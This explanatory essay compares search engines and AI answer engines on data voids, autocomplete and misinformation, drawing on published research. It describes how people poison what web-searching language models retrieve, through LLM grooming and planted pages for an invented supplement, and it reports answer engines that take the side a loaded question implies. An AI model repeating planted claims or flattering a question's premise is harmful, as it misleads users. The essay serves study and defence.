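# What answer engines can learn from data voids and autocomplete harms in web search

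## How search engines and answer engines handle a query

A search engine, such as Google or Microsoft's Bing, finds web pages that match the words a person types and lists links to them, with those most likely to be useful at the top. An answer engine also retrieves web pages, but it passes them to a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text), which writes one answer, usually with links. Google runs two answer engines: AI Overviews, which puts summaries above the search results for some queries, and AI Mode, which gives longer answers and takes further questions. OpenAI's ChatGPT works as an answer engine when it searches the web, and the company Perplexity built its product as one.

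Answer engines depend on search, so the easiest way to see what they change is to compare how both handle the same ordinary question. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives the harmless example of whether an iguana makes a good pet.

### The iguana question on a search engine

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. The company uses these copies to build an index, a lookup table that lists the pages containing each word. A page missing from the index cannot appear in the results.

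As the person types "iguana", the search engine suggests ways to finish the query, a feature called autocomplete. The suggestions come largely from other people's searches. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) found that Bing completed "subway" with "menu", "specials" and "coupons", because more of its users wanted the sandwich chain than the train.

The finished query matches far more pages than anyone could read, and the hard part is ranking them. Search engines consider relevance first. Golebiewski and boyd, who both worked at Microsoft, list some of the signals: the page's text and title, the words other sites use to link to it, what earlier searchers did with the same results, and the searcher's location. The software can use these signals without understanding the question. For example, pages with train timetables seldom describe sandwich toppings, and that pattern is enough to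 separate the two meanings of "subway" without anyone labelling them by hand.

A page can be about iguanas and still be wrong, so engines also estimate quality, for instance from how other sites link to the page. They also weigh freshness, which matters little for a query about what iguanas eat but a great deal for one about a shooting in the first hours after it happens.

A search engine returns a results page with a ranked list of links, each with a title and a short extract called a snippet. Images, news, advertisements and related searches may appear around the list. For a query about iguana care, the list might include a vet's advice, a pet shop's care sheet and a forum where owners discuss heating costs. The engine ranks these pages but doesn't reconcile them, so the reader has to notice if the vet and the shop disagree.

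Search works only if somebody has published something worth ranking. A data void is a query for which little relevant or reliable material exists, so poor material can dominate the results. Golebiewski and boyd's plainest example is "Harrold-Oklaunion", the name of a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page held mostly weather, property and directory sites that generate a page for every town in the country. They argue that an outsider with a new website and a little search engine optimisation (the craft of making pages rank well) could get onto that first page fairly easily, but not onto the first page for "basketball".

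### The same question on an answer engine

An answer engine must first decide whether to search, because a language model can produce an answer without searching. Southern (2026) explains in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that OpenAI counts a search in ChatGPT only when a question sends it to the web. A request to define a word usually does not trigger a web search.

Google runs an ordinary search whether or not it also shows a written answer. The company says AI Overviews should appear when they add something to the normal results and its systems have high confidence in the answer, which is the case for a minority of queries. Withholding here means choosing to show links or nothing instead of a written answer. AI Mode tries to answer far more questions, but at launch it also showed links instead when confidence was low, most often for questions about current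 events.

If the system goes ahead, it may not search for the question as typed. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's software breaks a request into many related searches, a practice known as query fan-out. For the iguana, these might cover adult size, diet, salmonella, lifespan and whether it is legal to keep one. In AI Mode, Google runs these searches at the same time across web pages, its shopping data and the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and things.

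Google's written answers draw on the same index as its ordinary search results, with no separate, cleaner set of pages behind them. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, a page can serve as a supporting link in AI Overviews or AI Mode if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show it in ordinary results with a snippet. There are no further technical requirements. Less is public about how ChatGPT's search works. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays The Verge, says it very likely relies in large part on Bing, alongside OpenAI's own index.

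The system then chooses a few of the retrieved pages to use. Google says that its core ranking systems guide this choice and that "top web results" support what an Overview tells the user. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared the sites cited in Overviews with the first page of ordinary results for the same queries, using 55,393 trending queries run from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. Of the cited domains, 29.8% did not appear on that first page. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that Overviews select sources by a mechanism distinct from Google's ranking. They may be right, but fan-out alone could produce much of the gap, because a page that ranks first for the fan-out query "iguana salmonella" may not reach the first page for the user's query, "is an iguana a good pet". In either case, the answer draws partly on pages that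 the user would not have seen on the first page of results for their own query.

The system then gives the model the question and text from the chosen pages, and the model composes its answer from that input. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation. Grounding means tying an answer to outside sources. To strengthen grounding in AI Mode, Google used reinforcement learning, training the model by rewarding statements that were likely to be accurate and that the input supported.

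Last, the system attaches links. Xu and colleagues describe AI Overviews as designed to let a reader trace every claim to a particular retrieved page. An unsupported claim is a statement that its cited pages do not back up.

Users can also ask follow-up questions. A user who has asked AI Mode to compare cats and dogs can then ask "Which one lives longer?", and the system will apply the new question to cats and dogs. Some answer engines also suggest follow-up questions. These suggestions are an answer engine's closest equivalent to autocomplete, though they appear after an answer rather than before it.

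### What a model learned and what it looks up

An answer engine can get a fact in two ways, and many arguments about its errors turn on which one was at work.

During training, a company runs a model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts that text well. The adjusted numbers capture patterns in the text, but a model may reliably output the statement that green iguanas eat plants with no record of which pages it came from. The numbers then stay fixed until the company trains the model again.

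When somebody asks a question, the engine retrieves pages from the current version of its index and adds their text to the model's input. If a town council banned pet iguanas last week, only retrieval can bring that into the answer.

False claims can reach an answer through retrieval or through training, and the two routes need different repairs. An answer engine can use a false page as soon as a search engine indexes it, and can no longer retrieve it once the search engine removes it. But deleting the page does not change a model that has already learned from it. People who want to plant false claims can target either route through LLM grooming, which means publishing false material in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) will learn or retrieve it. Site owners who want to keep their pages out also have to use separate controls for different systems. In its guide, Google tells them to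 limit what AI Overviews can show with the same controls that govern ordinary search, such as a "nosnippet" tag, while a control called Google-Extended covers training and grounding in some of Google's other systems.

An answer engine's finished answer mixes material from retrieved pages with material from the model's training. Xu and colleagues place AI Overviews closer to retrieval than to a chatbot answering from its training, but the text doesn't mark which words came from which source, and a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from the linked page.

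### Who words the search and who weighs the sources

Search engine users write their own queries, with whatever help autocomplete gives, whereas an answer engine that uses fan-out writes most of the queries itself, and the user may never see them.

The user's wording still matters. Google warns that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", and that ordinary search can do the same, since both aim to give people what they seem to be looking for. Each of those questions leans towards an answer. A loaded query goes further and assumes a disputed or false claim, as in "why did NASA fake the moon landing". In *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Kanchwala reports that, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches. Longer questions carry more useful detail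 but also leave more room for assumptions.

The work of comparing sources shifts more completely from the user to the answer engine. Xu and colleagues write that with a ranked list, Google decided what to surface "but users chose what to read and whom to trust". An answer engine chooses and reconciles sources before the user sees anything. If the vet and the pet shop disagree, the answer may report the disagreement or present one side without mentioning the other.

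People may not have compared many sources before AI Overviews either. Golebiewski and boyd reported that fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone past the first page of results, so most users were already choosing from a short list that the search engine had drawn up. Google still shows its list of links below the Overview. According to its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn Overviews off but can select a "Web" filter that shows only links. On the same page, Google advises people to open the supporting links, check important information in more than one place and ask several versions of their question, even though the summary was supposed to save them roughly that work.

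Fewer people seem to do that work when a summary is present. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Google replied in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. Both can be true, because Google's total does not show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without a summary.

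A list of search results also shows how much the web has on a subject, though nobody designed it to. Someone who searches for Harrold-Oklaunion and gets a page of weather and property listings can tell at a glance that the web has little on it. An answer engine's paragraph based on those same listings could read as smoothly as one about basketball. Unless the designers build in a signal that the sources were thin, the user has to open the links to find out.

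### How many people use answer engines

Google's products reach the most people. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) reported in May that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion. By July the company had combined the two into one search experience, so separate counts may soon mean less. The Overviews figure measures exposure more than choice, because it includes everyone who typed a query and found a summary above the links. Google search as a whole is also growing. In October, Pichai said that the number of queries was rising faster than at any time in five years, and credited the company's investment in AI (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

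ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. That number covers all uses of ChatGPT and probably counts some people twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that multiple accounts, devices and cookies create duplicates.

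The one recent figure for search alone comes from an interested party. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in November that its "search-like queries" had reached roughly a fifth of Google's volume. Fry did not say where the number for Google came from, and Southern notes that web traffic data give a different picture, so the figure is best treated as a rough claim. Still, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2023 that Bing held about 3% of the search market after more than a decade of effort, and ChatGPT would be well past that even if its true share were half what Fry claimed.

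## Three views of what answer engines inherit from search

Researchers and companies disagree about what happens to the old failures of search when a written answer replaces a list of results. On the supply view, the failures come from what the web contains, so answer engines inherit them and can use the same remedies as search engines. On the lost-cues view, a written answer makes the problem worse because it hides the thin or strange sources that a list would show. On the safeguards view, an answer engine can do better than a list because it can weigh sources, correct a false premise or decline to answer. Few people hold only one of these views, and one group of researchers makes some of the best arguments for two of them.

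### The supply view

In May 2024, soon after Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, people began sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One Overview recommended eating a small rock every day. Google traced it to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had searched for this before the screenshots spread, or written about it seriously. One of the only pages about the question was a satirical piece that a geological software company had republished on its site. The Overview repeated the satire and linked to it.

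Google called this a data void. It said Overviews usually go wrong because the system misreads the query, misreads a nuance of language on a page or has little good material, and that its other search features face the same difficulties. It also said Overviews are as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts shown above the results as a direct answer. If that is right, writing the answer adds few errors.

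In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to propaganda. They asked several chatbots about false claims from Kremlin-linked websites and concluded that data voids explained the few bad answers better than LLM grooming did. A void leaves an existing false story with nothing to outrank it. A false answer reaches a user only if the question is very specific, the subject is poorly covered and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Alyukov and colleagues think ordinary users will seldom meet all three conditions at once.

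Those who attribute the problem to a scarcity of reliable information want more support for journalism and academic research, and suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill likely data voids in advance. They also favour banners warning that search results may be unreliable, irrelevant or changing fast, and want search engines to pass the same warning to any chatbot that uses the results. They see drawbacks to blaming foreign manipulators, because Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their own reach to justify their budgets, and alarm about disinformation can also lower people's trust in reliable news.

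The supply view explains less well another famous error from the same weeks, the advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The web has plenty of serious writing about pizza, so scarcity is at best part of the explanation. The system also failed to recognise that the advice, which came from a discussion forum, was a joke.

### The lost-cues view

*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022), the main statement of this view, is older than ChatGPT. It responded to proposals from Google for a system that would answer questions as an expert does. Chirag Shah studies information retrieval and Emily Bender is a linguist, both at the University of Washington. They began with the reasons people search. The simplest is to look up a fact, but people also search to find out what their options are, to compare them, and to work out what they should have asked in the first place. For these other purposes,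 they need to see several sources and who is behind each one.

Someone who searches "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" might find pages from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organizations. A list of results shows the reader those names. A paragraph that combines some or all of these pages may leave the names out, so the reader can't tell who is offering what.

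Bender had encountered a small version of this problem in March 2020, when a friend needed medical advice. Bender searched Google for a nurse's helpline, picked a number from a snippet that named a reputable university and forwarded it. Bender told UW News in *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) that the friend waited a long time on hold for a nurse who couldn't help, because the friend had the wrong health plan. The number was genuine, but information about whom it was for was missing. A person would have asked about that, and a plain set of links would probably have revealed it.

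Bender's newsletter essay *Information is Relational* (2024) gives the clearest version of the argument about cues. Suppose a medical query returns links to the Mayo Clinic, the health site WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. An experienced web user has opinions about each and will weigh them accordingly. If a chatbot merges all four into one answer, the reader can no longer do that, even if the chatbot reproduces each source faithfully. The reader also never discovers the forum, and over the years gets less practice at telling sources apart. Bender grants, for the sake of argument, that the answers might always be correct, so better accuracy alone would not meet the objection. A change of setting also matters, since the advice about eating rocks was a joke in the satirical paper *The Onion* but looked like a recommendation under Google's name.

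Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, apply this to data voids. When a results page shows an odd mixture of blogs and fringe forums with no familiar name among them, readers can take that as a warning. They argue that a written answer hides this warning. In their example, a parent asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The seller made up the name and wrote every page that mentions it. The answer engine finds those few pages and produces a confident paragraph with citations. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) adds that people who get a written reply are less likely even to see which sources went into it.

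Shah and Bender also argue that a search system, like a human listener, accepts a question's assumption if it answers without objecting, and so affirms the user's point of view. In 2021, somebody asked Google for the ugliest language in India, which assumes that some language is the ugliest, and Google named Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, found something similar when they watched subject experts use answer engines. When asked why zoos should exist, or why they should not, the engines tended to argue for the side the question implied, even when the pages they cited covered both. The experts also disliked the assured tone, which one called the "God Voice".

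The Kannada answer and the helpline number both predate AI Overviews, and Google had copied each from someone else's page. Shah and Bender see this copying as the start of the same problem. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024) describes a Google result about seizures that reproduced a list from a university's page but dropped the words "Do not:" above it, so things to avoid appeared as things to do. Examples like this weaken Google's comparison of Overviews with featured snippets. Even if Overviews are no worse than snippets, which also strip text of its context, they could still be worse than a list of links.

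In their 2022 paper, Shah and Bender held that language models only string together plausible text and do not reason. That claim has dated, as models have improved a great deal since. Their argument about cues still holds, because it does not depend on models being unable to reason.

Shah and Bender also see problems with ranked lists. A page full of results that confirm a stereotype can give the impression that everyone believes it, and people who spread misinformation can get their pages listed beside credible ones. Shah told UW News that the four most dangerous words are "do your own research", because for most people this means typing in keywords and clicking on whatever confirms their biases.

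### The safeguards view

If Shah is right about how people search, the cues on a results page protect only the minority who read them. An answer engine could read them for everyone else. It can use its extra searches to identify claims that rest on a single page, and leave them out. It can respond to "why did NASA fake the moon landing" by explaining that NASA didn't, whereas a search engine depends on a debunking page ranking well. The answer engine can also decline to answer.

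Google says it requires every Overview to be supported by web results, holds Overviews about health and money to a higher standard, and tries to keep Overviews from appearing where it detects a data void. According to *Web search in Latin America*, language models often receive ranked results from a search engine and can reorder them, for instance to give trusted domains more prominence.

A company can be expected to praise its own safeguards, so outside support counts for more. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots mostly refused to endorse the false claims in the questions, and that when they cited propaganda sites, they usually treated the material as unverified or disputed. Their paper therefore supports the supply view on causes and the safeguards view on results. It also counts against Bender's 2022 statement that a language model can't take issue with a question that should not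 have been asked. Guerra and colleagues planted their own pages for answer engines to find and had the least success with loaded queries. They suggest that loaded wording may trigger safeguards, but they could not identify the mechanism.

Shah and Bender themselves report an experiment that favours the safeguards view. People with little knowledge of health information had to find a clinical trial that met certain criteria. Some found one using a conversational program, but none did using an ordinary search engine. The cues on a results page are of little use to people who cannot get from that page to the right source.

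Comparing sources is a weak safeguard when there are few independent sources to compare. Google concedes that AI Mode may return odd answers to unusual questions because it reflects what the web has on them, and that an answer may lean the same way as most of the web. In a true void, one author may have written all the available pages. Guerra and colleagues note that a data void can defeat both of the usual technical defences. Filtering out suspicious documents can fail because a planted page looks ordinary, and pooling independent evidence can fail because there is little of it.

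### What fits together and what does not

These views are largely compatible. Scarce sources can cause a bad answer, fluent prose can hide how scarce they were, and a good safeguard can catch some of these answers. Guerra and colleagues start from data voids, as the supply view does, but they also ask designers to restore some of the cues that lists of search results provide, signal uncertainty more clearly and flag claims with little support. Alyukov and colleagues want companies to show more clearly how sources shape an answer, partly because chatbots often cite pages that contradict their answers.

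Bender's claim that even a correct answer has a downside for the reader is harder to reconcile with the other views. Google judges Overviews by their accuracy, by users' satisfaction and by how long people stay on the pages they click. None of those measures would show whether a reader had become worse at judging sources. The remaining disagreements are about facts, so evidence can help resolve them.

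The three views differ on whether a single page can determine an answer. On the supply view it can, but only in a data void, where the same page would also have ranked first in the search results. People who hold the lost-cues view agree, and they expect worse consequences because the answer will seldom carry a warning. If the safeguards view is right, a single unfamiliar page should usually fail the engine's check for support, and the user should get a hedged answer or none.

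Another question is whether scarcity or manipulation is to blame. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would make propaganda turn up in answers to both broad and obscure questions, whereas scarcity would confine it to obscure ones. The two causes can coincide, as when the seller of Ulvexa creates scarcity by inventing the word. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids in this way, but think the Russian network they studied republishes material too indiscriminately to be doing so. The lost-cues view doesn't depend on the cause, because an answer in paragraph form hides an accidental void as well as a deliberate one. On the safeguards view, an engine should reject a known propaganda site's claims in either case.

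The three views disagree most sharply about errors that answer engines introduce when they write an answer. If Google was right in 2024 that Overviews generally don't make things up, nearly every wrong answer should trace back to a wrong or misread page. If the lost-cues view is right, answers should include unsupported claims and drop qualifications even when every source is sound, as with the seizure list. People who trust in safeguards can accept that these errors occur and still expect newer systems to make fewer. Well-covered subjects are the best place to test these views, because a shortage of sources can't explain mistakes there.

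The views also differ on suggestions and loaded wording. In *Where Do Queries Come From?*, Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) point out that different queries for the same need return different results, and worry about outsiders who try to nudge searchers towards misinformation. That fits the supply view, in which a suggestion or loaded phrase does harm mainly by leading to worse pages. The lost-cues view implies a further harm, because the answer endorses the premise and a follow-up suggestion can then build on it. On the safeguards view, wording should matter less than it does with a list of results, since the engine can rephrase the search, dispute the premise and choose which suggestions to offer. None of the three views settles whether people end up believing what they are steered towards.

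Finally, the three views differ on which remedies transfer. On the supply view, nearly all of them do, because whatever improves the index improves the answers drawn from it. Holders of the lost-cues view would keep those remedies but call them insufficient, because a banner that reaches the model doesn't help unless the reader sees it too. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* also argues for some "friction", a small effort that gives people the chance to question a result. The safeguards view puts more weight on withholding answers, which has its own drawbacks. Guerra and colleagues warn that distinguishing planted falsehoods from niche, minority or emerging opinion may need human judgement, and an engine that withheld its answer whenever sources were few would also fail people with honest questions about Harrold-Oklaunion.

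## Data voids in web search

The term "data void" comes from Microsoft. In 2016, danah boyd was reading online forums where people discussed how to "pwn" (beat) Google by capturing rarely used search terms. Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Bing, was worried that conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups were refining similar techniques. Companies had long chosen unusual brand names so that their sites would come up first. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that this looked different because the people involved were building up a body of material around a phrase for curious people to find, rather than promoting a single website or claiming credit for the phrase.

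Golebiewski coined the term "data void", and he and boyd published a short report in May 2018 and a second version in October 2019. Google preferred "information gap", and boyd said this was because Golebiewski worked at Microsoft. The 2018 report included voids that nobody had set out to exploit. An image search for "CEO" returned dozens of white men, partly because most chief executives were white men and partly because photo agencies mostly gave that label to pictures of white men. Searchers then clicked on those pictures, which could move the pictures higher in the results. The 2019 version sorted voids into five types.

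### The five types

Breaking news creates a void because people start searching for a name before anyone reliable has written much about it. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, until a gunman attacked a Baptist church there in November 2017. Golebiewski and boyd describe how people on Twitter and Reddit set out to link first the town and then the gunman to Antifa, a loose movement of militant left-wing activists. Within hours they had influenced the first page of results, got "Antifa" into the suggested searches and prompted journalists to ask whether the rumour was true. Newsweek ran a headline that said Antifa was responsible for the murders and attributed the claim to far-right media only in the last few words. Search engines cut those words off, so Newsweek appeared to confirm the rumour.

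*Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared the timing of searches with the timing of news stories. The San Antonio Express and a few blogs addressed the Antifa rumour fairly quickly, but the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected it hours or even days after most people had stopped searching. Reporters said a newsroom might publish something within 20 minutes of a shooting but couldn't name a suspect until the authorities had confirmed the name. But when a faulty app delayed the results of the Iowa Democratic caucuses in February 2020, several news organisations addressed claims of vote rigging during the peak in searches or slightly before it.

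Manipulators can also create a void by attaching their own meaning to a phrase and publishing pages that use it before most people have heard it. The 2019 report calls these strategic new terms, though the words may be old. "Crisis actor" originally meant someone who plays a victim in an emergency drill. After the 2012 shooting at a school in Sandy Hook, Connecticut, conspiracy theorists began applying it to real victims to suggest that the attack was staged. Searches for the phrase stayed low for years, with small peaks after other shootings. In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, and conspiracy theorists accused a survivor, David Hogg, of being a crisis actor. CNN interviewed Hogg about the accusation on the evening of 20 February, and searches peaked the next morning. By then Vox, USA Today and others were debunking the accusation, and EC and colleagues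 think that anyone who looked up the phrase would almost certainly have found accurate pages.

Filling a data void with news coverage may only move the problem to another search phrase. After the press wrote about "black on white crime", the phrase that the Charleston murderer Dylann Roof had typed into Google, white nationalists switched to "white victims of crimes by blacks".

An older phrase can become a data void if writers stop using it before searchers do. Anyone who still publishes under the old wording then has the newest pages. Guerra and colleagues repeat the 2019 report's example of "social justice", where pages by opponents mocking "social justice warriors" replaced material from activists and institutions. This type of void fills slowly. The example is the least convincing of the five, since universities, churches and charities never stopped writing about social justice.

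A subject with plenty of good coverage can still have a data void under one of its names. In the summer of 2018, during a scandal over sexual abuse in the Catholic Church, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned separate sets of pages with different political slants. Search engines don't always connect two phrases for the same thing, especially when the choice between them is political. Manipulators can keep the results separate by sticking to their own wording, and a searcher who has picked up that wording may never see the other pages.

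The fifth type is queries so disturbing or loaded that few reliable authors use the same words when answering them. "Did the Holocaust happen?" used to bring up pages by Holocaust deniers. Historians have written an enormous amount about the Holocaust, but they mostly take for granted that it happened, so their work may match the question less closely than a page written to dispute that. Golebiewski and boyd expect a query like this to keep returning bad results until somebody publishes good pages that outrank them.

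### Why the first publisher has an advantage

Ordinary ranking rules help whoever gets to a void first. If almost nobody else uses a phrase, the pages of the people promoting it are the most relevant by default. Search engines also learn from what earlier searchers did, but a rare query has little history. Links from other sites normally help separate good pages from bad, but von Nordheim, Bettels-Schwabbauer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The different worlds of Google* that like-minded sites can supply these links by linking to one another.

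After an event such as a shooting, search engines give more weight to fresh pages, which adds to the advantage. A rumour takes minutes to write and a confirmed report takes much longer, so the newest pages may well be the least reliable. When a term is outdated, the same preference favours pages by the only people still using it.

The advantage shrinks once established outlets publish, since search engines give news sites more weight. Deleting the bad pages achieves less because, Golebiewski and boyd argue, new ones can easily replace them if there is nothing better to rank. Even a debunking can spread a rumour to people who hadn't heard it.

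Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026), in *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media*, tried to measure how long shortages last. They followed five COVID-19 vaccines in six European countries from January 2020 to April 2021. For supply, they counted Facebook posts, tweets and news articles about each vaccine, and for demand they used Wikipedia page views and Google searches. To make supply and demand comparable, they divided each day's figure by its average over the whole period, then subtracted demand from supply. They counted a day as part of a void if the result was unusually far below zero.

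The longest voids lasted 29 days, including one on Facebook in Italy for the Moderna vaccine. Sources were less credible during voids. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, gives its best sites a score of 100. Those sites accounted for 34% of the rated Facebook posts on normal days but 21% during voids. On Twitter, the share from sites in the lowest rating band rose from about 22% to 27%.

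These voids differ somewhat from the ones that Golebiewski and boyd described. By this measure, a void can occur while many people are writing about a topic, as long as interest in it has grown faster. The quality figures also describe social media posts rather than search results, and Scalco and colleagues don't claim that the shortage caused the drop in quality. On Facebook, the share of the least credible sites rose only from 5.5% to 6.1%, and most of the share that the most credible sites lost went to sites with middling scores.

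### Telling people what to type

A data void does little harm if nobody searches for it, so manipulators need to get people to search. An easy way is a search directive, a message urging people to look up a particular phrase for themselves. Golebiewski and boyd explain how this might work with Harrold-Oklaunion, the Texas community whose search results are mostly weather and property listings. A manipulator could build a website about the town, then mention its name on talk radio or edit Wikipedia to say that a well-known person came from there. Curious listeners and readers might then search for the name and find the website.

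Conspiracy theorists have long told people to "do your own research." Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* traces the spread of this advice to Milton William Cooper, who gave it on a radio show in the 1990s while discussing the Kennedy assassination and alien life. Fans of the radio host Alex Jones, anti-vaccine activists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory later took it up. The US Surgeon General's office also gave similar advice in 2021, suggesting that anyone unsure about a health claim should "type the claim into a search engine" to see whether a credible source had verified it.

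One advantage of a directive over a link is that people who type a phrase and read the results may feel that they found the information independently, whereas people who follow a link know who sent them. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier work, including Francesca Tripodi's research with church groups, in which people forgot they had been prompted and took what they found as authentic. A directive also determines the wording of the search. A parent who has read on a forum that only "Ulvexa" helped somebody's child will search for that word rather than ask a general question about safe supplements, which would bring up many independent pages.

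A directive can have this effect without anyone intending it. CNN's interview with David Hogg was meant to refute the accusation, but it led many people to search for "crisis actor". In every case that EC and colleagues examined, some mainstream coverage came before the peak in searches. That coverage supplied reliable pages, so people who searched at the peak probably got better results than the few who searched earlier.

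In their 2019 report, Golebiewski and boyd held that a data void is generally not a liability until something makes searches for it increase. EC and colleagues disagree and think the quiet years before then may do more damage. Few people searched for "crisis actor" between 2012 and 2018, but those who did could find the conspiracy theory uncorrected, and a community of believers had time to form. When interest rose, these believers were already there to spread the theory. The timelines EC and colleagues compiled can't settle the disagreement, because they show when articles appeared and not which pages searchers saw or believed.

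They also suspect that the decisive moment often comes before the search. A person who asks Google whether the Holocaust was real has already come across that doubt somewhere. In the 2024 essay, boyd writes that manipulators who discussed data voids were targeting people who felt isolated and wanted somewhere to belong, and that a better ranking algorithm doesn't change how those people feel.

### Checking false news with a search engine

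The best evidence that searching can mislead people comes from *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). Between late 2019 and 2022, the researchers ran five experiments in which people read recent news articles and judged each one true, false or unclear. They encouraged only some participants to search online before deciding. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to provide the right answers.

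Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that, among 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false claim as true. Four repeats by the same team gave consistent results. The 19% is a relative increase, so if 30 people in 100 would have believed a false article without searching, the increase would bring that to about 36. The effect also appeared for heavily covered subjects such as the pandemic, and for articles that were already months old, when fact-checks should have been easier to find.

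One experiment recorded what people typed into Google and what appeared on the first page of results. More than a third of those who searched about a false or misleading article came across misinformation. About one search in ten used the article's own headline or web address, and more than half of those searches returned misinformation besides the article itself. The wording could greatly change the results. One article claimed that COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates were leading the United States into an "engineered famine", a phrase that only low-quality news sources used, so people who searched for it mostly found pages from those sources. Of the searches that included the phrase, 63% returned unreliable results, while none of the searches that left out "engineered" returned any misinformation.

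The rise in belief was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality information, which is consistent with bad results causing it. This evidence is weaker than the main finding because the researchers decided who would be prompted to search, but participants chose their own search terms. Someone already half convinced may have been more likely to type "engineered famine", and might have believed the article whatever Google returned.

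Another result suggests that people treat almost any repetition as confirmation. Aslett and colleagues found that searching consistently increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but they found no consistent increase for true stories from mainstream ones. Searching seems to have helped obscure outlets most, perhaps because readers doubted them more to begin with and finding the same story on a second page removed those doubts.

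Other researchers have raised two objections, both reported by Scientific American. Danaë Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania noted that not all participants could decide whether to search, so the experiments don't show what people do naturally. People who choose to check a story may be more careful than people told to check it. Joel Breakstone of Stanford University pointed out that the fact-checkers sometimes disagreed, and that searching had a larger effect on the articles they disagreed about. Some articles may simply have been confusing. Breakstone's objection gives more reason to doubt that the extra belief was mistaken than to doubt that searching caused it.

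A smaller experiment found the opposite. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched videos containing misinformation, rated their credibility, searched the internet and rated them again. The average score for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and trust in the speakers fell too. The subject may explain some of the difference, since people checking a pandemic video could draw on plenty of health coverage, but not all of it, because Aslett and colleagues found their effect for pandemic stories as well. The method of searching may matter more. Breakstone's research has found that people become less likely to believe misinformation if they look up who is behind a page instead of the claim.

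### Differences between engines and languages

Some voids depend on the search engine as well as the web. Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, ran six queries on five search engines in March and May 2021. To keep browsing history from affecting the results, they used software that imitated a person searching in a browser, running on servers in California, Ohio and London. Two people read the 375 different pages that appeared on the first pages of results and recorded whether each promoted a conspiracy theory.

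Google returned almost no pages that promoted conspiracy theories, apart from a few for "new world order". Yandex, a Russian search engine, returned the most. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo fell in between, but for "flat earth" and "illuminati", roughly a quarter to a half of their results promoted the theory. All five engines had much the same web to search, so the differences must come largely from ranking. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo partly rely on Bing, which helps explain why the three had similar results. ChatGPT's search probably relies on Bing too, although Bing's results may have changed considerably since 2021.

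No search engine returned a page debunking conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the query "9/11". Urman and colleagues suggest that this is due to a data void, because official accounts of the attacks don't discuss the theories and most pages that do discuss them support them. Google still kept the supportive pages out of its results, so good ranking can make up for some kinds of data void.

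Google did worse in a 2015 analysis by Ballatore, cited by von Nordheim and colleagues. Across 15 well-known conspiracy theories, 48% of Google's results were conspiratorial and 33% debunked the theory. The two audits used different queries, so the actual improvement may be smaller than the difference between their figures. Some users don't want this improvement, and *Googling the Big Lie* (2024) reports that conspiracy theorists have praised DuckDuckGo for making alternative views more visible.

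English-language audits probably show Google at its best. Von Nordheim and colleagues collected 1,259 links from Google searches about 11 conspiracy theories, in 12 countries and 10 languages. Most results were neutral or debunked the theory, but for some theories the quality varied sharply between countries. It was lower in countries with less press freedom and fewer democratic rights, where surveys also found more belief in conspiracy theories. The pattern disappeared in countries that use a global language such as English or Portuguese. Searchers in Ghana can benefit from debunkings written in Britain or the United States, but those in Serbia depend much more on material published in Serbian. The supply view would predict this, though Google may also put less effort into countries where it earns less from advertising.

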